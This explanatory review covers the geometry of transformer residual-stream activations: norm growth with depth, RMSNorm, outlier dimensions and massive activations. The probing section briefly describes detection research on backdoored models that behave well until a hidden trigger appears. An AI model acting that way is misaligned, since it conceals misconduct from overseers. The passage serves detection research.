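# The geometry and structure of activations in the transformer residual stream

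## What is the residual stream, and what data does it produce?

The residual stream is the set of vectors that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, updates as it processes text. The model keeps one vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for each small piece of the text, and each stage of the computation adds to that vector. After the final stage, the vector for the last piece of text determines the model's prediction of what comes next. Researchers often study these vectors to find out what a model represents, or modify them to change its behaviour, and their methods rely on assumptions about how the vectors are structured.

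The current view of the residual stream goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021), which described it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but lets all the parts of the model exchange information. The practice of treating a network's internal vectors as data is older, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces it back at least to Jeffrey Elman. In 1991, Elman applied principal component analysis to a small recurrent network and followed its internal state from word to word through a sentence.

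### How a transformer updates its vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024 and researchers still use to study activations, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), one token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. A lookup table gives each token an embedding, a list of d numbers that serves as the token's first residual vector. The value of d is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16,384 in the largest model of the same family.

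The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes positive weights that sum to one over the tokens of the text, then uses them to take a weighted average of linear transformations of those tokens' vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel (32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B). The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, processes each token separately. It expands the vector to a longer one (14,336 numbers in this model), applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to d numbers.

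A rule called the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A token's residual vectors therefore depend only on the text up to and including that token. Adding a paragraph to the end of a text doesn't change the vectors of the earlier tokens.

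Write h(i) for the residual vector of one token after i blocks, with h(0) as the embedding. In the design that most models now use, each block makes the same kind of update:

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(RMSNorm(h(i)))

F stands for whichever block comes next, with its own learned weights. When that block is an attention block, F also takes in the normalised vectors of the earlier tokens, which the short formula leaves out. A layer makes two such steps, attention and then feed-forward. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, unroll the recurrence into a sum. With F₁ for the first block, F₂ for the second and so on, the vector after n blocks is

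h(n) = h(0) + F₁(RMSNorm(h(0))) + F₂(RMSNorm(h(1))) + … + Fₙ(RMSNorm(h(n−1)))

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with two blocks each, so its final residual vector is the exact sum of the embedding and 64 block outputs, all with equal weight. The terms are not independent, because each block computes its output from the sum of all earlier terms. Deleting an early term therefore also changes the later ones.

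The model's prediction can also be written as a sum. The last matrix turns the final residual vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, Ferrando and colleagues can split each score into a contribution from each block. But their formula omits the normalisation between the last layer and that matrix, which divides every contribution by a common factor that depends on the whole sum.

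### RMSNorm

RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation, rescales a vector x to a standard size:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and g is a list of d learned gains that start at one. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed the operation in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* to reduce the computation LayerNorm requires, since LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the d entries. They found that models trained about as well without the subtraction and ran 7% to 64% faster.

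RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d, so when all gains are one, RMSNorm outputs √d · x/‖x‖, which is how *Transforming Rank* (2026) writes it. This output points in the same direction as x and always has length √d, which is 64 when d is 4,096. Multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change the output. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13).

Blocks thus receive the direction of the residual vector without its length. The stream keeps the length because each block adds its output to the unnormalised h(i). The length still matters, since a block output of a given size changes the direction of a long residual vector less than that of a short one.

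This arrangement is called pre-norm because the normalisation comes before the block. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, while GPT-2 and the Llama models are pre-norm, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) notes. A post-norm model normalises after each addition, which rescales the entire sum, so it does not keep a plain running total.

Some newer designs also replace the plain running sum. Hyper-connections keep several parallel vectors per token and mix them at each step. Attention residuals store the output of every earlier block and give each new block its own weighted average of them. González-Martínez and colleagues report that such designs improve language modelling at scale, and that their own variant predicted text better than a standard pre-norm transformer at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In a model with hyper-connections,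 "the residual vector after layer 10" is an array of several vectors. With attention residuals, there may be no single running vector to record. Findings about the standard stream may not hold for these models, so researchers would have to test them again.

### The shape of the data

Researchers record activations by running a text through the model and saving the residual vectors, usually one per token after each layer. A text of T tokens then gives an array of T × layers × d numbers, where d is the length of each vector.

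| Text, in Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens | Layers | d | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short sentence | 12 | 32 | 4,096 | 1,572,864 |
| A page or less | 500 | 32 | 4,096 | 65,536,000 |

The longer text, about 2,000 characters of English, takes up 131 megabytes at two bytes per number. Studies count layers differently. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 33 layers for this model, presumably because it includes the embedding. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) takes a snapshot before every block, which gives 64. "Layer 16" can therefore refer to different places in different papers.

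The array is large but highly redundant. The model's weights do not change during a run, so the 500 tokens determine all 65 million numbers. There is also redundancy between layers. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) proves that, in a pre-norm transformer, the residual vectors of all tokens at any one layer fully determine the prediction of the next token. The last token's vector is enough on its own only after the final layer, because until then the remaining attention blocks still use the earlier tokens' vectors.

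Two of the three axes are ordered: tokens by their position in the text, and layers by their place in the computation, which is why Fernando and Guitchounts treat depth as a form of discrete time. The d coordinates, which they call "bookkeeping channels of a shared workspace", have no order, so coordinates 17 and 18 are not neighbours just because their numbers are adjacent.

### Length, angle and spread

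The norm of a vector is its ordinary length, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

A cosine is hard to interpret without a baseline, and in high dimensions the baseline is unintuitive. It is the cosine between two random unit vectors, each equally likely to point in any direction. By symmetry, we can rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to one and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean zero, again by symmetry, and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about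 0.016. Nearly all random pairs are then within three degrees of a right angle, and a cosine of 0.1, which looks negligible, is more than six standard deviations from the mean.

Fernando and Guitchounts used a baseline of this kind to test whether neighbouring layers coordinate. They measured the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the 64 directions in which small changes to a layer's input show up most strongly in its output and the 64 directions to which the next layer responds most strongly. Random sets would overlap by 64/4,096, again about 0.016. In the three models they examined, the measured overlap was at or near that figure, so what might have looked like a weak link was about what chance would produce.

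The covariance of a set of vectors describes how their coordinates vary together. For coordinates j and k, it is the average of (x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k) over the vectors x in the set, where μ is their mean. It is positive if the two coordinates tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. When j and k are the same coordinate, it equals that coordinate's variance. The covariances of all pairs form a d × d matrix C, which has more than eight million distinct entries when d = 4,096.

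Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes this matrix. It finds the unit vector v along which the data vary most, which is the v that maximizes vᵀCv, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to v, and so on up to d directions. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each. If a handful of eigenvalues make up most of the total, the data lie close to a low-dimensional flat sheet. A set of n vectors has at most n − 1 components with any variance, so the 500 vectors that one layer produces for one text can span at most 499 of the 4,096 dimensions, regardless of the model's capabilities.

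PCA measures from the mean of the data and cosine similarity measures from the origin, so they can give very different results on the same vectors. Suppose every vector is the sum of a common part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Any two vectors then have a cosine of 9/10 and look almost alike, but subtracting the common part reduces the cosine to zero. For data like these, the random-vector baseline is wrong, and the typical cosine between unrelated tokens is a better one.

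### Where the data depart from ordinary samples

Most textbook statistical methods assume a table in which each row is an independent sample and the columns have roughly comparable scales. Activations violate these assumptions in three ways.

Residual stream activations contain a few extreme values, some of them thousands of times larger than the median. Because variance squares deviations, even one such value can dominate an analysis. For example, 500 vectors with unit variance in each of 4,096 coordinates have a total variance of 4,096. If one entry in one vector is changed to 1,000, that entry supplies about a third of the new total, and PCA will return its coordinate as the leading component.

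Attention also mixes information from preceding tokens into each vector. The word "bank" enters Llama 3.1 8B with the same embedding in every text, but its vectors in later layers differ depending on whether the preceding text is about money or a river. Because of this mixing, 500 vectors from one article are not 500 independent samples, and an error estimate that treats them as independent will be too small.

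Texts also differ in length, so their arrays do not stack into a rectangular table. An analyst can pool all tokens into one long list, but then a 500-token text counts about 42 times as much as a 12-token one. Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, which gives a table of 1,000 rows per layer and removes most of the dependence between rows. However, this table contains no activations from the middle of a passage, and the choice of tokens can itself change the result.

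### Probing and steering

Probing means fitting a simple classifier to predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment or a word's part of speech, from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the d coordinates, and its weights define a direction. Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its output. This is usually done by replacing h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α is a strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the mean activations of two contrasting sets of prompts. Both methods commonly treat a concept as a direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis.

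How much a probe's accuracy reveals about a model depends on how the activations are distributed. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that behaved well on ordinary prompts but misbehaved when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues derived the probe direction from a few pairs of prompts, such as a question about doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. When activations were projected onto this direction, a prompt with the trigger scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The probe was a good detector, but its accuracy gave little reason to think that the model used that particular direction. Dependence between samples can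 also make a probe's accuracy misleading. If tokens from one article are in both the training set and the test set, a probe can score well by detecting the article's subject instead of the property under study.

In steering, the right strength α depends on how long the residual vectors are at the layer in question. Suppose that v has length 1, α is 10 and v is at right angles to h. Adding αv turns h by 45 degrees if h has length 10, but by only about two degrees if h has length 300. The smaller turn hardly changes the next block's input, because the block receives only the vector's direction.

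## How does the stream's scale change with depth, and do single coordinates matter?

Residual vectors grow longer as they pass through the layers. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm rises by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly 8.3-fold over the whole stack. Researchers plotted these norms on a logarithmic scale in 2023 and got nearly straight lines from layer 5 to layer 41, which indicates exponential growth. They left out the first token of each text because its norm grew far faster in the early layers. However, the norm grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models, and it fell over part of the depth in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

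If block outputs are independent and have equal variance, the variance of their sum is proportional to the number of blocks, so the norm grows as the square root of that number rather than exponentially. *ResiDual* (2023) starts from this assumption, and *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also derives linear growth in variance for pre-norm transformers. With square-root growth, the norm in GPT-2 XL would increase about 2.9-fold between layers 5 and 41, whereas growth of 4.5% per layer gives a 4.9-fold increase.

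The baseline also implies that each block changes the stream's direction less than the block before it. If all outputs have the same length and are perpendicular to the sum so far, the fourth output turns the sum by 30 degrees and the 64th by 7. With exponential growth, the outputs lengthen along with the stream, so the turn does not have to shrink.

### Why later blocks write longer vectors

The pre-norm design probably causes this growth. Blocks read only the stream's direction, so when the stream doubles in length, a block's output must also double to have the same effect on what later blocks read. Growth could also reduce the influence of old content. To delete a component v, a block would have to write −v at exactly the right length, but normalisation removes the information about that length from the block's input. Adding longer vectors can instead shrink v's share of the stream. At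 a growth rate of 4.5% per layer, a component that no later block renews loses half its share of the stream's length in about 16 layers. Norms fall in some EleutherAI models, which suggests that blocks can sometimes cancel old content, perhaps because the stream's length is predictable enough.

Part of the growth comes from the weights. When the researchers fed random vectors of a fixed size to GPT-2 XL's feed-forward blocks, the outputs grew from layer 30 to layer 43 at about the rate seen on real text. This is a loose test, since random inputs switched on about four times as many hidden units as real ones. The block outputs were also too short to explain the growth if they were at right angles to the stream, so they must point partly along it. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer's output must be 30% as long as the stream if it is at right angles, but only 4.5% as long if it points in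 the same direction. Why training favours growth is still a matter of conjecture.

Larger RMSNorm gains can also lengthen a block's output, because they enlarge its input. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 models from nine families and found that the gains grow with depth, most clearly before the feed-forward blocks. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gains for about 99% of the coordinates followed the same nearly steady rise.

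### Measurements on newer models

Norms also grow in newer models, but the rate can vary a lot within a model. In Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports fairly stable norms over the first three quarters of the layers and a sharp rise in the last quarter. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found a milder version in Llama 3.1 8B, where the steps between successive snapshots lengthened most steeply in the last third of the model. The stream's norm grew even more than the steps did, and the cosine similarity between successive vectors rose with depth.

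The scale also differs between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the norm at five layers, not including the last ones, and found that it grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each of these layers, the vectors in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times longer than those in Llama. A steering strength that works in one model can therefore be far too weak or too strong in another. Because the norm grows with depth, vectors from different layers do not come from one distribution. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026), which models depth as time, therefore uses a separate distribution for each layer.

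### The cost to deep layers

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth wastes much of a model's depth. They analyse the derivative of a pre-norm block, the matrix that describes how small changes in the block's input change its output. This matrix is I + R, where the identity I comes from the addition and R from the block's computation. Normalisation divides by the size of the stream, so R shrinks as the stream grows, and the block comes closer to passing its input through unchanged.

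For many layers, the proof bounds the derivative of the final output with respect to the first layer's input by the product over layers of 1 + A/σ + B/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the stream at each layer. If σ² grows exponentially, the factors approach one so quickly that the product stays bounded no matter how many layers are added. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed vectors and weights, and it shows only that σ² grows at a rate between linear and exponential. It also treats A and B as constants of the network, but in GPT-2 XL the later blocks have a larger effect for a given input, which offsets some of the division by σ.

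Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models without retraining. Removing a deep layer usually reduced accuracy only slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while removing an early one could reduce it a lot. BERT-Large, a post-norm model, showed the reverse. They also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalise. The post-norm one behaved like BERT-Large, which makes it more likely that pre-norm is why deep layers matter less in the other models. They then measured the angle between the vectors at successive layers. In Qwen3-8B it was below 36 degrees for nearly half the layers, and in LLaMA2-13B it was close to zero over the final third. An angle of 36 degrees is still a substantial change, so the LLaMA2 result is much stronger evidence that some layers do little.

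Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input to layer ℓ by √ℓ. In a 130-million-parameter model, it held the variance at the last layer to about 25, compared with as much as 175 without it. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71 in a one-billion-parameter model. This improvement does not show that the deep layers contribute more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling with three diagnostics of how much a model uses its depth and found no discernible benefit. In the larger models it tested, changes to later layers had smaller effects with LayerNorm Scaling than in the baseline.

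The underlying observation has held up better than the remedy. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that, at a fixed width, deeper models have a higher variance at the last layer and more redundant layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) found that the ratio of the size of R to that of the whole derivative fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. The identity therefore matters more in later blocks, but those blocks still change the stream considerably. In OLMo 3 7B, nearly all layers were already close to the identity at random initialisation, and training moved the early and middle layers further from it than the late ones. Growth during training therefore can't fully explain why late layers resemble the identity.

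Srivastava and Kanan dispute that the stream's growth is a defect. Their method, LayerRoPE, replaces each layer's separate gains with shared ones, which a few numbers scale and rotate according to depth. It does this at the input and output of each block. After training, blocks read smaller inputs and write larger outputs, and the stream's variance is 4 to 100 times that of the unmodified design. By their estimate, LayerRoPE still reached the loss of a standard 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model with 3.4 times less compute. In narrow models, its loss improved almost steadily up to 512 layers, while standard pre-norm stopped improving after 256. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so the comparison is reasonably fair. These results suggest that a large stream need not be harmful if the blocks can adjust how they read from it and write to it.

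In *Attention Residuals* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead replace the plain sum because they think it dilutes each layer's contribution. Kimi K3, a large released model, uses this design. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), its 93 layers are grouped into eight blocks, and each read can draw on at most nine sources, including the embedding.

### Rotating the stream

So far this section has discussed only the length of the whole vector. Its individual coordinates should have no special role, because one can rotate the stream without changing what the model computes.

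Let R now be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I, and replace every residual vector h with Rh. If we also replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, it computes WRᵀRh = Wh, the same result as before. If we multiply the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream by R, each block adds Ro instead of its original output o. Rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number. All predictions stay the same, although nearly every coordinate of every residual vector has changed. Researchers therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis.

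The normalisation qualifies this in three ways:

- Without normalisation, any invertible matrix would do in place of R. With it, the matrix must preserve lengths, which leaves rotations and reflections.
- The learned gains multiply each coordinate separately, so they do depend on the axes. But W(g ⊙ x) equals (W diag(g))x, where diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. One can therefore absorb the gains into the next matrix before rotating.
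- LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). This singles out one direction in the space, but no single coordinate.

The argument is about which functions the model can compute. It does not guarantee that training treats all coordinates alike.

### Special coordinates and the Adam hypothesis

Trained models do have special coordinates. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues reported that removing a few outlier dimensions disrupts BERT, a post-norm model that reads text in both directions. In 2022, while working on quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, Dettmers and colleagues found coordinates in large language models with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. If one 8-bit scale from −127 to 127 has to cover a value 20 times larger than all the rest, only the integers from −6 to 6 are left for the rest.

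Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why these outliers line up with coordinates. A feature stored in a random direction should contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. But in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

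To avoid depending on a threshold, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d coordinates of one residual vector, with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

K = (1/d) Σ ((x_j − m)/s)⁴

The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like samples from a normal distribution, so their expected kurtosis K is 3. The same is true for a sum of features in random directions. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so it is very sensitive to outliers. If 1,279 coordinates are standard normal and the remaining one is 20, K is about 74. Elhage and colleagues averaged K over many tokens and found values far above 3. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same vectors, K was almost exactly 3.

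They then tested possible causes:

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Normalisation with no mean subtraction and a single gain for all coordinates | Performance unchanged; tails as heavy or heavier |
| Random rotation of a trained model's weights | Almost no change in loss |
| Training with one rotation between the stream and all blocks | Stream kurtosis near 3; heavy tails in the axes that the blocks use |
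| Training with a different rotation at every read and write | Stream kurtosis near 3; only small tails in the blocks' axes |

The first row rules out LayerNorm as the cause of the outliers. The other three count against the floating-point explanation, which holds that models keep large and small values in separate coordinates to reduce rounding errors. If models needed to do this, rotation should have harmed them, but the rotated models trained about as well as the baseline. The last two rows also show that the outliers follow the axes of the weight matrices and become large only when all layers share the same axes.

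This left Adam, the optimiser that updates the weights during training. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. For example, if two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1, Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, at 45 degrees to the axes. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has components of about 7.1 and 7.0. Adam again moves equally along both, but this step lies along the first original axis, almost exactly in the direction of the gradient. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either case.

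Elhage and colleagues attributed the high kurtosis to Adam after ruling out the other explanations they considered, but they allowed that some other mechanism might be responsible. A direct test would be to train the same model with an optimiser that has no per-weight scaling and check whether the kurtosis drops to 3.

### Continuity across layers

Coordinates also largely keep their values from one layer to the next. Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 passages through Llama 3.1 8B and correlated each coordinate's value at one snapshot with its value at the next. The correlations started above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose with depth, and coordinates tended to keep their sign. Fernando and Guitchounts found this surprising in a stream without a privileged basis.

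Residual addition already predicts a high correlation between a coordinate's values before and after a block. If the block adds an independent amount with 30% of the coordinate's standard deviation, the correlation is 1/√1.09, or about 0.96. At 75% of the standard deviation, it is still 0.8. The coordinates of a rotated stream also change by addition, so they should show much the same continuity. These correlations are therefore weak evidence that the original axes are special.

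Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) followed coordinates through training. They sorted coordinates into groups with correlated activations and compared those connected to many groups with those connected mainly to one. In OLMo 3 7B at initialisation, no layer amplified the two kinds significantly differently. By the end of pretraining, 24 of 32 layers did, usually amplifying the well-connected coordinates more. The median difference was only a quarter of a standard deviation, and in Gemma 4 E4B the coordinates connected mainly to one group were more often the ones amplified more.

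### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

The rotation experiments address why outliers align with coordinates, but not what the outliers do. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied their function in the last layer of eight models in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They recorded activations for 50,000 fragments of Wikipedia text and ranked the absolute values of all coordinates together. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its median value fell in the top 1%, so it had to be extreme for at least half the inputs. Massive activations, by contrast, are single values at particular tokens.

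Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand. Macocco and colleagues set these outliers to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. They also tried the reverse, setting all the other dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Outliers set to zero | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
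| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. A few coordinates therefore matter a great deal in six of the eight models.

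In five of those six, the outlier dimensions favour frequent words. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments and used 195 different tokens. With those dimensions removed, it used 11,116 different tokens, compared with 7,504 in the intact model. Common words are good guesses when a model has no other information about a text, and "the" and "a" alone made up 7.5% of the correct answers.

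The effect works through the last matrix, which computes each token's score as a sum with one term per coordinate. Macocco and colleagues could therefore separate the outlier dimensions' contribution from the rest. In Pythia, the outlier dimensions added about 5 to the score of "the" both when the model predicted "the" and when it predicted "States". In the second case, the other 5,084 coordinates raised the score of "States" above that of "the". The outlier dimensions thus act like a constant bonus for common words, which the other coordinates must outweigh for the model to predict a rarer word.

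This bonus does not require special coordinates. Rotating the final vectors and the last matrix together would spread the bonus over all coordinates without changing any score. Word frequency explains what the outlier dimensions do, but their alignment with the axes needs another explanation, such as Adam or the separately trained gains. In Pythia, many outlier dimensions coincide with unusually large entries in the final normalisation's weights and biases and in the main output directions of the last feed-forward block. In Llama 3 8B, only the feed-forward block seems to contribute.

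The finding applies to the last layer, and most of the outlier dimensions there are not outliers in earlier layers. It also doesn't hold for every model. In OPT and Gemma, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the scores nearly cancel out. StableLM depends heavily on its outlier dimensions, but they don't favour any particular word. The effect may even be reversed in BERT, since Puccetti and colleagues observed in 2022 that it tended to predict more frequent words after they removed its extreme dimensions. They used a different kind of model and a different definition of an outlier, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

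Checkpoints from Pythia's training show that the model began overusing common words before most of its outlier dimensions appeared. After 500 steps, it had only one outlier dimension but already overused words such as "the", "and" and "of". Many more outlier dimensions appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000. By step 16,000, removing them reduced accuracy from 37.6% to 34.3%.

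## Why are a few values thousands of times larger than the rest?

Outlier dimensions are large for most tokens, but the largest values in the residual stream occur at only a few tokens, often just the first. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations. They loosely define a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output.

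In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes in one layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. The short texts tested produced about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four were massive. These were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline, and the coordinates were the same across texts. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occurred only at the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. Mixtral 8x7B also had them at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". GPT-2 had them at the first token, which probably explains why that token's norm grew so much faster than those of other tokens in GPT-2 XL.

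Sun, Chen and colleagues also found outlier dimensions in the two LLaMA2 models, 10 in the smaller and 25 in the larger. None matched the coordinates of the massive activations.

The massive values barely depend on the text. Over 100 long texts, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model uses these values by changing them only in the layer where they first appear, then running the remaining layers as normal.

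| Massive activations | WikiText perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | WikiText perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score roughly 40%. Setting four massive values to zero therefore left the 7B model about as accurate as guessing, while zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. Replacing the massive values with constants also did no harm, so the model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias, the constant b in a linear function Wx + b.

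### How a feed-forward block produces them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the values to the stream, and one or a few late blocks remove them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of the 64 blocks adds them and the 62nd removes them, and both are feed-forward blocks. The blocks in between typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the residual addition carries the massive values through the middle of the model nearly unchanged.

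The feed-forward blocks in these models use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input. For a normalised input x, the output is

F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU hardly changed the vector W_gate x at tokens with massive activations. If SiLU(z) is replaced by z, every term in the output is the product of two linear functions of x, so the output is quadratic. With gᵢ and uᵢ for the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, output coordinate k is

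F(x)_k ≈ Σᵢ W_down[k,i] (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) = xᵀ S_k x

Here S_k is a symmetric d × d matrix that depends only on the weights. A symmetric matrix has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, so xᵀ S_k x is a sum of squared projections onto these eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. For most coordinates no eigenvalue stands out. For the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. With s for its unit eigenvector, this leaves

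F(x)_k ≈ λ (s·x)²

RMSNorm gives x the length √d, if the learned gains are absorbed into the weight matrices. Since s has length 1, s·x equals √d · cos(s, x), and the output becomes

F(x)_k ≈ λ · d · cos²(s, x)

The paper's last line gives λ√d · cos(s, x), which appears to be missing the square in λd · cos²(s, x). With the square, the output averages λ for an x in a random direction, because cos² averages 1/d, and equals λd for an x that points along s. When d is 4,096, the aligned input therefore produces an output 4,096 times as large as a typical input of the same length. Without the square, the ratio would be only about 64. With perfect alignment, an eigenvalue of about 0.62 is enough to produce a value of 2,557.

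The massive coordinates of a model share nearly the same eigenvector s, so they become large at the same tokens, and the ratio between their values is the ratio of their eigenvalues. This fits the earlier measurements well. In LLaMA2-7B, the two standard deviations, 141 and 83, are both 5.5% of the corresponding means, as expected if the two values rise and fall together.

### Is the trigger a direction or a coordinate?

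In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this explanation. They tested six models and found that the approximation SiLU(z) ≈ z roughly held in only one. They propose instead that a single input coordinate triggers the massive activations.

The main example is Llama 3.2 1B, run on sequences of five random tokens. In one sequence, coordinate 894 of the input to the relevant feed-forward block was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four. Every other coordinate of the first token was below 2 in magnitude. When the block was given random vectors with a few large entries, it produced massive activations if the largest entry was swapped into coordinate 894, but not if it was swapped into coordinate 0 or 1742. Random vectors carry no linguistic meaning, so this shows that the block responds to a large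 value in coordinate 894 itself.

The output of a gated MLP block grows quadratically when one coordinate of its input x takes a large positive value t and the others stay fixed. Each hidden unit has a gate weight and an up weight for that coordinate. If the gate weight is positive, SiLU passes its large input almost unchanged, and multiplying by the up projection gives a term proportional to t². If the gate weight is negative, SiLU returns almost zero, so the unit contributes almost nothing. In Llama 3.2 1B, one hidden unit out of 8,192 supplies nearly the whole t² term. That unit writes to the residual stream through one column of W_down, and a few entries in that column are much larger than the rest.

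Both accounts describe a quadratic amplifier that a rare input triggers. They differ on the role of SiLU and whether the trigger is a mixture of coordinates or mainly one. The random-vector test is strong evidence for a single coordinate in Llama 3.2 1B, but this may vary between models.

The normalisation before the feed-forward block can help to trigger massive activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B first appear in layer 7. RMSNorm's learned gains in that layer enlarge the first token's vector far more than other tokens' vectors, because much of it lies in coordinates with large gains. The feed-forward block then makes the result hundreds of times larger.

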